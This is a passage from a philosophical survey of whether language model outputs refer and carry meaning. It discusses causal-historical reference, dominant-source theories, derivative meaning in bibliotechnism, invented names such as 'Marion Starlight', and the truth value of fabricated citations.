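Putnam made a similar case for kind terms, words such as "water" and "elm" that stand for a kind of thing. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Nobody could tell the two liquids apart without chemistry, so at a time when nobody on either planet knows any, English speakers and their counterparts on Twin Earth have matching beliefs about what they call "water". But the English word refers to H2O and the Twin Earth word to XYZ, so an English speaker who said there was no water on Twin Earth would be right.

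Mandelkern and Linzen argue that scientists discovered that water was H2O without changing what "water" meant. The word already differed in meaning between Earth and Twin Earth before chemists analysed the liquids, because people on each planet had learned and used it around a different liquid.

Putnam's other example is set on Earth. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. This is partly because English speakers have long used the word for those trees. Putnam thought it is also because ordinary speakers defer to experts about which trees the word refers to.

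### Text with a history

People who doubt that a model's words refer often start from the model's lack of contact with the things those words would name. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, describes a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might learn to use "coconut" just as they do, but it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts. A model trained only on text has likewise never touched an apple or sorted apples from oranges. It receives only form, that is, symbols in a certain arrangement, and the arrangement does not determine what the symbols stand for.

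Mandelkern and Linzen accept that form alone does not determine reference, but they deny that a model receives only form. In their example, Luke has never had any contact with Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, yet when Luke uses the name "Peano", it refers to Peano. Reference therefore does not require experience or knowledge of the thing. Luke's word is connected to Peano by a history of use in his community, which the ants' trail lacks. The text a model is trained on also has such a history, because people wrote "Peano" to refer to Peano. The model cannot discover that history, but Luke doesn't know the history of his word either, and is even wrong about it. So if a model's use of "Peano" continues the history in the right way, its word also refers to Peano.

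The answer now depends on whether the model continues the history, which Mandelkern and Linzen treat as a question about whether it belongs to the speech community. They call this question tricky and say they have no decisive considerations either way. In favour of membership, they note that chatbots take part in conversation in apparently ordinary ways, which puts them closer to Luke than to the ants. They accept that further argument could overturn this evidence. They claim to have shown only that one tempting argument against reference, the argument from isolation, does not work.

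They also consider two reasons for excluding models from the community. One is that a member must be able to draw the usual inferences with a word, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". But these inferences rely on connections between words, which are what a language model learns best.

The other reason is that members need the right intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the required intention can't be to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs. Luke intends to speak truly, so in that sense he intends to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, but he still refers to Peano. A more plausible requirement is that a speaker must intend a word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. Few people think about this explicitly, and small children couldn't explain it, so the intention would have to be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model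 can have such an intention, but they warn against demanding more of models than of children.

Their last thought experiment is about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably agree that Izzy has joined the speech community and referred to Peano. This is a good answer to the octopus argument, since Izzy is just as isolated as the octopus. It is less helpful on whether models have intentions. Izzy is a human who plainly wants to get out, so someone who doubts that models intend anything can readily accept that he does.

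### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) replies that a word's history contributes less to reference than Mandelkern and Linzen hope. He points out that Kripke sometimes spoke of a causal connection between a name and its bearer, but described how a name is passed on in terms of speakers' intentions. On Kripke's account, when Ostertag uses "Nixon", the name refers to Nixon partly because the person he learned it from used it for Nixon, and partly because he intends to use it for the same man. If a model has no such intention, the chain linking the name to Nixon reaches the training text but not the model's output.

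Mandelkern and Linzen could avoid this problem if a word's history were enough to fix what it refers to, without anyone's intentions or beliefs. Ostertag calls this view naive externalism. He acknowledges that they do not explicitly endorse it, but he thinks their optimism relies on it and argues that it fails even for people.

His argument uses a theory of explanation on which "Why P?" always means "Why P rather than Q?" Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, and only about one in ten of them do. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan do not. If only John had untreated syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis and they didn't, even though he might not have developed it. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Untreated syphilis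 meets this condition because only John had it.

Naive externalism explains why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because H2O, unlike XYZ, is part of the history of the English word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every H2O molecule contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people used the word around H2O, they also used it around oxygen, and the word's history connects it to both. Appealing to a baptism doesn't help, because anyone who pointed at a river and named the stuff in it was also pointing at oxygen.

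Ostertag then considers whether expert usage could solve the problem. Chemists apply "water" to pure samples of H2O and never to pure oxygen, so perhaps the rest of us refer to H2O by deferring to them. But chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, and drinking water is not pure. We would have to defer only to what they say when doing science, and it is hard to see how we could single out those occasions without any beliefs about them. Even in the laboratory their usage varies. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but in an experiment sensitive to isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass), she means something more specific by "water".

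The oxygen example shows that causal contact alone is not enough to determine what "water" refers to. But the same problem arises for people, whose word "water" does refer to water and not to oxygen. Something must explain this, perhaps that early speakers were interested in a liquid they could drink and wash in. Whatever it was, it settled what the word refers to long before anyone collected training text for a language model. A child who learns "water" today doesn't have to rule out oxygen, and neither would a model, provided that it can inherit the word as the child does. Mandelkern and Linzen write of histories of referential use, which can include the interests and intentions of the people who used the word.

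The more serious difficulty is therefore the lack of intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the relevant intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Design in place of intention

Koch tries to show that a model's words can refer even if it has no mental states. The intention Kripke requires is meant to exclude people who have stopped following the existing practice, like the aardvark's owner. Koch thinks a speaker needs this intention only when she first adds a name to her vocabulary, and that afterwards it is enough if she does not intend to use the name differently. Something has to keep her use continuous with earlier use, and because people can use a name however they like, in their case it has to be an intention. Developers build a language model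 to use words as people used them in the training text, and Koch argues that this design secures the same continuity.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) agrees that names in model output refer, but he objects to Koch's claim that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as people. Models learn from the statistical distribution of words and represent words as vectors, and people don't appear to learn language that way. Models also can't see a beach ball and call it red. Green also doubts that the absence of a contrary intention is enough for reference. If a woman mentioned Barack Obama several times and then told us she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would be less confident that she had been talking about the former president.

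In a reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch says he was describing what developers build models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that, on the causal-historical account, a speaker can refer to the bearer of a name without being able to recognise it. Both answers seem right, but the Obama example is harder to answer. Koch could say that the woman's remark counts against her because people normally have such intentions, so a person without them must be doing something odd, such as reciting sounds. A model without intentions would not be odd in that way.

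Green's own proposal relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as part of a language and in keeping with its grammar. Suppose Green says "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "The dog barks", without knowing what it means. If he is sensitive to the fact that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, he has performed a phatic act, and "mbwa" refers to dogs even though he doesn't know it. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would contain no words, because grammar had no influence on how it settled. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their output consists of real words with their ordinary meanings. The proposal has the advantage of also covering words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

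Koch objects that phatic acts do require intentions. Austin wrote that the speaker utters the words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that she must intend them to belong to it. If an English speaker coughs and the cough sounds exactly like "go", she has not said the word. But a cough is not sensitive to grammar either, so Green can exclude it without mentioning intentions. Koch's objection is also hard to reconcile with his own theory. If a model's design can replace the intention that Kripke required, it is unclear why it could not also replace the one that Austin required. Green could make the same substitution, but he would then have to rely on the claim about design that he wanted to avoid.

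*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects to Koch on different grounds. It denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication and bases their reference on the designers' purposes instead. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because developers who want a chatbot to give true answers about Peano need it to use "Peano" as other people do, and would treat any departure from that usage as a fault.

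### The dominant source of the information

Cappelen and Dever wrote *Making AI Intelligible* before chatbots were in wide use. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rejects a mortgage application from a woman named Lucie because it rates her a high risk. They pointed out that Kripke's account doesn't apply to SmartCredit as it stands, because the system never points at anything and never intends to use a word as others do. They concluded that the account is too closely tied to how humans do things, and that philosophers should look for a more abstract version that also fits machines.

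The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of a young man, nicknamed "Turnip", who leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip and call him by that name. At first the name still refers to the man who left, because nearly everything the villagers associate with it comes from him. As they get to know the newcomer, more and more of what they associate with the name comes from him, until eventually the name refers to him. Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, even if that information is false of the source.

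Cappelen and Dever apply this to machines with the principle that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of the information in Lucie's file comes from Lucie, SmartCredit's verdict is about Lucie, even if some of the file is wrong or concerns somebody else. The system doesn't need to intend this. For a language model, the information would be everything in the training text associated with "Peano", such as statements about his axioms for arithmetic and his career in Turin. Nearly all of this information comes from Peano, directly or through other sources.

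Some information counts more toward dominance than the rest, so quantity alone does not determine which source is dominant. Cappelen and Dever think the weights depend partly on the system's users, and that we should choose the interpretation that gives those users the most knowledge. They imagine a program that receives data about the whole American economy but gradually comes to rely on the data from California. Whether its sentence "The economic outlook is good" is then about the United States or California may depend on what its users want to know. If so, how the sentence was produced would not be enough to fix what it refers to, because facts about its readers would matter too.

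Names that many people share are a problem for the principle. Training text contains information from a great many men named Muhammad, but the Prophet is probably the source of more of it than anyone else. If a model's "Muhammad" referred to the dominant source of this information, a sentence about a local dentist named Muhammad would be about the Prophet. The obvious remedy is to divide the information into separate files, one for each man, but something must then determine which file each occurrence of the name belongs to. When a human speaker uses the name, the person she has in mind naturally determines the file.

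The causal-historical account has a similar difficulty, since the name "Muhammad" belongs to many causal chains. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Kripke introduced his requirement about the speaker's intention partly for such cases. If a man names his dog after Fidel Castro, his intention to use the name in a new way keeps his later remarks about the dog from being about the Cuban leader.

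Context may also determine which of several things a word refers to. Green discusses a model whose training text uses "Aristotle" for both the ancient philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis. A sentence about the doctrine of the four causes is probably about the philosopher, and one that mentions Jackie Onassis is probably about the magnate. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where the surrounding sentences can show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. The experiments on "bat" and "bear" also suggest that a network's vectors could distinguish different bearers of a name, although those experiments tested ordinary words, not names.

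Evidence of what a name refers to is still different from whatever makes it refer to that. A reader can use the rest of the conversation as a clue to what a human speaker has in mind. If the model has nothing in mind, the conversation alone would have to determine what the name refers to, and sometimes it won't. Green accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which Aristotle the sentence concerns. This seems tolerable, because human speakers are sometimes ambiguous without realising it. Sentences containing such a name would lack a definite truth value, but most sentences about the four causes would not have this problem.

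### Consumers of names

Grindrod thinks much of the debate has relied on theories of how thoughts and other mental states come to be about things, when it should have used theories of how words do. He doubts that language models meet the conditions in the theories of thought, but argues that they can still use words meaningfully, because users of a language can depend on a system of meanings that already exists.

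One theory Grindrod uses comes from Evans's later work. Each name has a naming practice, which includes information that people associate with the bearer. Producers have met the bearer and can add to this information, while consumers have only picked it up from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we refer to Aristotle as fully as his friends did. Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored the associated information, as their detailed and flexible answers show, but they depend on human producers to keep names connected with the world.

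Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to deal with shared names. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that something else, such as how the conversation continues afterwards, could distinguish between the bearers of a shared name. Evans's best-known example also gives some reason to think that intentions matter less than Kripke supposed. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, although he intended to use it as others did. It now refers to the island, so intending to preserve a name's reference does not guarantee that the reference stays the same. The example shows that later practice helps determine what a name refers to, though not that people can pass on a name without any intention.

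Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory, according to which people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. An inscription gets its function from this history of copying and does not need a mental state behind it on each occasion. The ants' trail has no such history, since it resembles words only by coincidence. A language model outputs a word because training has made the network sensitive to the circumstances in which people used that word, so people's reasons for using it help explain why the model outputs it.

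Grindrod contrasts this with a bigram model, a simple program that chooses each word based only on the word before. He thinks that such a program analyses usage too shallowly for the function of a word to explain the program's output. But a bigram model also copies words that people wrote for a purpose, so if copying is what matters, it is unclear why the depth of analysis should make a difference. If depth does matter, internal processing has a larger role than the history of copying suggests, and Grindrod would need to say how much depth is enough.

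Pepp, who denies in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) that passing on a name requires an intention, reaches a similar conclusion in a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* She calls meaning subjectivist if it comes from the beliefs and intentions of the person producing the words, and consumerist if it comes from the language itself, whatever that person believes or intends. Human speech has both kinds of meaning. A model's output has only the consumerist kind, but Pepp argues that this meaning is not an illusion, and that anyone who thinks it is counts only subjectivist meaning.

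### Meaning without reference

Other writers look for meaning inside the system and give reference a smaller role. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning arises from conceptual role, the way a system's internal states relate to one another. Part of what "elm" means, for example, is that an elm is a tree and that trees have leaves and roots. Language models plausibly capture many such relations, but Piantadosi and Hill say that nobody can tell whether a model does from its architecture, training text or training objective, and that the only way to find out is to examine how its internal states are related.

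The AND-gate that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss is an objection to this view, because a pattern of relations does not determine what the pattern is about. An AND-gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If high voltage stands for "false", exactly the same gate computes "or":

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means "true" | If high means "false" |
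|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true and true: true | false or false: false |
| high | low | low | true and false: false | false or true: true |
| low | high | low | false and true: false | true or false: true |
| low | low | low | false and false: false | true or true: true |

Twin Earth raises the same problem for words. People on the two planets draw the same inferences with "water" but use it to refer to different liquids. Conceptual role could still be part of meaning, and may be most of the meaning of words like "and". But "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" can be a false claim about Peano only if something connects the name to him, and relations between internal states do not seem to provide that connection.

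Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, agree with Strawson that people refer and words do not, and they add that people do it with minds that models lack. In their view, a word is an instruction to the brain's systems for thinking. Luke's text message and the ants' trail give those systems exactly the same data, but we suspect an intention behind the message. Baggio and Murphy also doubt that a history of use could explain reference in general. Even if the history of "Peano" can be traced back to a man, it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" or "love" could be traced back to, if not a concept.

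This last point limits the scope of the causal-historical account but does not weaken it for names. Another of their arguments seems to support the opposing view. They ask whether anyone would care about a model trained only on pictures of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, even if it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, and they consider the answer obvious. But if the two models obviously differ, the difference must be that people wrote Wikipedia to say things, since the text could be identical in form. This is what Mandelkern and Linzen mean by a history of referential use.

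Baggio and Murphy want to keep checking what models output. They recognize that if "Peano" in a generated biography refers to nobody, we could not call the biography's claims about him true or false, and they worry about leaving everything to readers' competing interpretations. They therefore replace reference with aboutness. On their view, a model's summary of physics papers does not refer to electrons, but it is about electrons, because the same claims would be about electrons if a person had made them. People can then evaluate the text much as before. However, this assumes that we can say what the claims would be about if a person had made them, and for names the usual explanation of that is still the causal-historical account.

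### Whether the Peano sentence is false

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". On the accounts of Koch, Green, Grindrod and Pepp, its "Peano" refers to Peano and the sentence is false, like Luke's. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* supports the same verdict by appeal to the designers' purposes. Mandelkern and Linzen would call the sentence false if the chatbot belongs to the speech community, which they think is likely but not certain. Ostertag's doubts support a different verdict. If models have no intentions to refer, and if reference requires deference, the name refers to nobody and the sentence is neither true nor false.

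On Baggio and Murphy's view, the string is about Peano, and a reader who knows the history of logic will judge it false, but only relative to how readers understand it. Conceptual role alone doesn't determine whether the string is true. Adding that a name refers to whatever best fits its role would make "Peano" refer to Peano for a model with plenty of information about him, but it would also bring back the description theory, which wrongly implies that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel.

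The principle of the dominant source gives the expected answer for any ordinary chatbot, because nearly everything in its training text about Peano comes from Peano. But Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine a model that has learned about Peano only from the one-sentence article that misled Luke. Suppose the article's writer had read about Gödel's proof and confused the names. All the model's information about "Peano" would then come from Gödel, and on a strict reading of the principle, its sentence would be about Gödel and true. On Kripke's account, the chain of uses of the name leads back to Peano, so the sentence would be false.

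In this odd case, the history of the training text could change the sentence's truth value, so a reader who accepted the principle could not judge the sentence without knowing what the model had learned from. If the model was trained on much of the internet, she can assume that "Peano" has its usual source, and she needs to know only who proved the theorem.

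## New sentences and invented names

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare means what the original means, although the photocopier has no intentions and knows nothing about Shakespeare. If a language model only copied sentences from its training text, its output could be true or false in the same way. But models also produce new sentences, which have no original to take their meaning from. Even if each word refers to what people use it to refer to, something still has to make the whole sentence a statement.

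Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to explain how a language model's output can have meaning without crediting models with minds. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's description of language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. They use "bibliotechnism" for the view that models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's output can have only derivative meaning, the meaning a text has because it is suitably copied or built from text that a person meant. The word "Shakespeare" in a printed copy of a biography has derivative meaning because the author meant the poet when she wrote it. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident, the copy would still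 be about Shakespeare.

### From copied words to new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald discuss much simpler programs before turning to language models. An n-gram model chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text. If n is 1,000, hardly any run of 999 words occurs twice, so the model copies long passages. When it outputs "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is true, as it would be in a photocopy of the text.

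If n is 1, the model ignores the previous words and in effect copies each word at random from the training text. Each word is a copy of one that somebody meant, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. The output as a whole is nearly always gibberish, but by luck it could be "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that this string would be meaningless, like sand that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence. Its words have the right history, but they form a sentence only by accident.

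For a bigram model, where n is 2, the probability of "Shakespeare wrote plays" is

P(Shakespeare) × P(wrote | Shakespeare) × P(plays | wrote)

The last factor does not include "Shakespeare", so the model would be just as likely to continue with "plays" if the sentence had begun "Nixon wrote". A large language model would use P(plays | Shakespeare, wrote) instead. Lederman and Mahowald think short phrases from a bigram model may be meaningful, but its longer sentences probably are not, because their parts are not connected in the right way.

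Lederman and Mahowald's most useful example is a program that finds the names in a sentence and replaces them with names drawn at random from its training text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody had written that sentence before, but they hold that it is meaningful. It is also false, since Plato lived about two thousand years earlier. Two causal pathways lead to the new sentence. The first connects the word "Plato" with earlier uses of the name. The second runs from the original sentence to the new one and preserves its grammatical structure, which supplies what they call the "glue" between the words. The program that draws single words has only the first pathway.

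### Intelligibility

A large language model's glue must come from some general feature of the training text, because the model does not start from one sentence and swap the names. Lederman and Mahowald propose that this feature is intelligibility. Grammar is not enough, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". An inscription is intelligible in English if and only if someone could understand an inscription of the same string in line with the conventions of English. An intelligible sentence can be false, like "Shakespeare was born in 2023", or even meaningless, like the sentence that the wind left in the sand. The test is whether the process that produced a sentence is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of the text it drew on.

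Lederman and Mahowald test whether a model is sensitive to a property by asking whether its output would reliably have the property if its training text did, and reliably lack it if its training text did not. They call this a rough test, neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity. Language models seem to pass it for intelligibility, because they nearly always produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The program that draws single words fails, because it produces gibberish whatever text it draws from.

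The test does not require a program to work with words. A photocopier responds to ink, but it reliably produces words when someone feeds it words. A program that picked single letters according to their frequency would hardly ever produce a word, but one that took the previous nine letters into account might do so reliably, and Lederman and Mahowald would then count its words as meaningful. So if they are right, a language model's words can be meaningful even though its tokens often don't match units of meaning.

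On this account, whether a string has a truth value can depend on which program produced it. "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is true if it comes from a language model or a program that copies long passages, but neither true nor false if it comes from a program that draws single words. Koch similarly says that "Kripke was a philosopher" is not an English sentence if a random letter generator produces it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* adds the case of an exact duplicate of a language model that came into existence by accident, without training on human-written text. The duplicate would perform the same calculations and output the same strings as the original, but it would not be providing truths. The same conclusion follows from derivative meaning, because the duplicate's words would not be copies of anything.

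Truth therefore depends on the mechanism through both the history of the words and the kind of process that combines them. In practice, a reader can still take both for granted. If each of the five words in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" made up one in ten thousand of the words in the heap, the chance of drawing them in that order would be (1/10,000)⁵, or 1 in 10²⁰. A page of fluent text is thus overwhelming evidence that its source was not drawing words at random.

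The account is less clear about borderline cases. Sensitivity to intelligibility comes in degrees, and the n in an n-gram model can take any value between 2 and 1,000, but a sentence either has a truth value or doesn't. Lederman and Mahowald do not say how sensitive a model must be for its sentences to have truth values, and they are cautious even about bigram models. This is not a serious problem for judging today's chatbots, because they are far from borderline.

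### The same statistics with other meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, but only because a photocopier preserves the original's meaning. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means something because Rachel Carson meant something by the original and the machine did not change it much. A photograph of the ants' trail has no more meaning than the trail, and a very careless copyist of *Silent Spring* might lose Carson's meaning. A language model changes its sources far more than a photocopier does, so whether its sentences are meaningful depends on whether sensitivity to intelligibility preserves meaning.

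They argue that it does not, and begin with a dilemma about the word "understand" in the definition. If a reader can understand a string without interpreting it as its producer does, every string is intelligible, because a reader can interpret any string by the conventions of some possible language. A model's output would then have only ersatz meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If understanding does require the reader's interpretation to match the producer's, nobody can understand a model's output, because a model without communicative intentions has no interpretation to match.

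Lederman and Mahowald can accept the first half of this dilemma, because they already grant that the wind's sentence is intelligible but meaningless. A model's sentence, unlike the wind's, is causally connected to text that people meant. The dilemma would refute their view only if that connection made no difference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that it makes a difference for photocopies.

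Their other objection uses English*, an imaginary language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. Suppose English* speakers had written all of a model's training text, and that text had exactly the same statistical properties as ours. Training would presumably produce the same weights, and the model would give the same output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

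But a photocopier would also produce the same marks if *Silent Spring* were a book in English\*, and its copy would then mean what the book meant in English\*. Nobody would infer from this that photocopies of English books are meaningless. The example also changes what the text means without making it unintelligible, since speakers of English\* understand it. Lederman and Mahowald's test concerns what would happen if the training text were unintelligible, and the example doesn't show that.

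The example shows that a model's weights do not determine what its sentences mean. "Plato was born in 1564" could be false from a model trained on English and true from an identical model trained on English*. Someone who examined only the network could not tell whether the sentence was true, but a reader who knew the language of the training text could.

Building a new sentence still differs from photocopying one. A photocopier reproduces a sentence whose words somebody has already combined, whereas the meaning of a new sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how the grammar combines them. If a word is ambiguous, the model's processing must also carry over the right sense, which photocopying doesn't require. The experiments on "bat" and "bear" give some reason to think that the model's processing usually does this.

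### Marion Starlight

Derivative meaning can explain the meaning of new sentences made of old words, but models can also invent names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight" as someone born in the 18th century who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name could not have inherited its reference from that text.

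They think a drawing task makes the problem harder. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the figures in it and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to these figures before, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

Perhaps the intentions of people outside the training text make the new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

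- **The raters whose judgments developers use in posttraining.** Models without this training also produce apparently meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do these tasks well enough.
- **The model's designers.** A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended every reading to stand for a temperature. But suppose that two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
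- **Whoever wrote the prompt.** A program that generates random text could produce the same prompt by chance, and the model's reply would seem just as meaningful.
- **The readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it makes meaning too easy to come by. Suppose that a species of frog croaked only on nights before rain, and that the croak sounded like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have produced an English word.

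The example of the two teams is also an objection to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which bases reference on the designers' purposes. A defender could reply that the team measuring probabilities still wants the model to treat words as English speakers do. But that purpose is about existing words and does not obviously cover a name the model has just made up.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest instead that the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but predicts nothing, since we can only tell that an apple wants to fall by seeing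 it fall. Saying that a friend bought coffee because she wanted some lets us predict that she won't want more after several cups. Treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it.

Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would involve the training text and an enormous number of weights. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor and has general beliefs about professors, which predicts most of what the model will say. If its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs. They do not require the model to be conscious or to have a particular internal state for each belief.

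Interpretationism makes the claim about Robespierre testable. Researchers could have the model continue its description many times from the halfway point and ask each time whom it had in mind. If it always named Robespierre, an intention to refer to him would explain this well. If it sometimes named Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the guillotine the same day, it would be doubtful that the model had settled on anyone. Either result would be stronger evidence than a single description that fits Robespierre.

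### Whether the description is enough

Stone and Stojnić deny that the new names need an intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and gives much the same description of Marion Starlight. The friend is thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the French Revolution, but has misremembered the facts. Stone and Stojnić hold that the text is still about Robespierre. In another example, a friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant the names the other way around. They say "Ted" still names the rooster. In their view, the circumstances in which someone introduces a name and the conventions governing the sentences that introduce it determine what it refers to.

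This does not bring back the description theory for "Peano", which already had a history when Luke picked it up. "Marion Starlight" has no earlier history, and Kripke's account also lets someone introduce a name by describing its bearer. Stone and Stojnić add that the description can introduce the name whatever the speaker had in mind.

The drawing supports Stone and Stojnić better than the story about Barras does. "Ted is the rooster" directly identifies Ted, so the friend's mistake resembles the quiz contestant's slip, where the words kept their ordinary meaning. The description of Marion Starlight only gives clues. If you guessed Robespierre and your friend said the answer was Barras, you would probably object that Barras survived the Thermidorian Reaction, which treats the clues as false statements about Barras. Stone and Stojnić could reply that you were now talking about what your friend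 meant, not what the words meant, but the example alone doesn't show whether they would be right.

A description also has to fit only one person. Much of what GPT-4 wrote fits Saint-Just as well as Robespierre, and if nothing else determines which of them "Marion Starlight" refers to, there may be no fact about it. It is also unclear how many of the clues could be wrong before the name stopped referring to Robespierre. If the name referred to whoever fitted every clue, a mistaken clue could not be a false statement about him.

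For names like "Ted", however, Stone and Stojnić's proposal offers defenders of bibliotechnism an explanation that does not require models to have intentions. "Rooster" inherits its meaning from the training text, and the sentence then uses that meaning to introduce "Ted". Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who denies that models have intentions needs a new theory of how names begin, and Stone and Stojnić's proposal is the start of one. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simpler option of accepting that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but denying that its invented names refer. A sentence about Marion Starlight would then have no truth value, even though a reader could guess whom it described.

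None of these views requires readers to examine the network. Stone and Stojnić would have them look at the drawing and at the words that introduced the name, and interpretationists would have them look at more of the model's behaviour.

### Papers that do not exist

Robespierre existed, and the difficulty was how a new name could refer to him. An invented citation may have nothing to refer to. A chatbot might output "Smith (2019) showed that coffee improves memory", with a title and journal, when no such paper exists. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors had published real work on roughly the same topic. Tay points out that such references predate language models.

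Reynolds gives a reason to expect models to produce them. He predicts that training preserves the statistical features of a practice more consistently than the identity of particular sources. A model could therefore learn very well what a citation looks like, and which surnames and topics go together, without learning which papers exist. The sentence about Smith would pass Lederman and Mahowald's test for derivative meaning, since it is intelligible and its words have the usual history, which leaves the question of whether it is false.

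Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, would say that it is, if "Smith (2019)" is short for a description such as "the paper that Smith published in 2019 under this title". On his theory, a sentence containing "the" makes a claim about existence. "The father of Charles II died on the scaffold" says that exactly one person was the father of Charles II and that this person died on the scaffold. In modern notation, a sentence of the form "The F is G" becomes

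∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

On this reading, the sentence is true if and only if exactly one paper fits the description and that paper shows that coffee improves memory. If no such paper exists, the sentence is false, whether or not coffee improves memory.

Russell also had to explain the negative sentence, "Smith (2019) did not show that coffee improves memory." The paper doesn't exist, so it isn't one of the papers that failed to show this. Yet if "Smith (2019) showed that coffee improves memory" is false, it might seem that its negation must be true. On Russell's theory, the negative sentence has two readings. It is false if it means that there is such a paper and it did not show this, and true if it means only that no such paper showed it.

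Strawson would treat the sentence about Smith like the one about the king of France, as neither true nor false. *Strawson on Referring* explains that he thought we can attribute a property to something only if we have succeeded in referring to it. Unlike a sentence made by drawing words at random, the sentence about Smith is still meaningful, so it lacks a truth value for a different reason. Frege's view of names also makes it questionable whether a sentence containing "Odysseus" has a truth value. As Schüle explains, Frege held that the name can have a sense, which is roughly a way of picking something out, without referring to anything.

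Invented citations might be a kind of fiction, like sentences about Odysseus. Reynolds discusses Ruyant's (2026) proposal that a chatbot's outputs are props in a game of make-believe, which would explain why a sentence about a nonexistent paper can make sense. But a student who looks for Smith's paper in a library wants to know whether it exists, and she is not playing a game.

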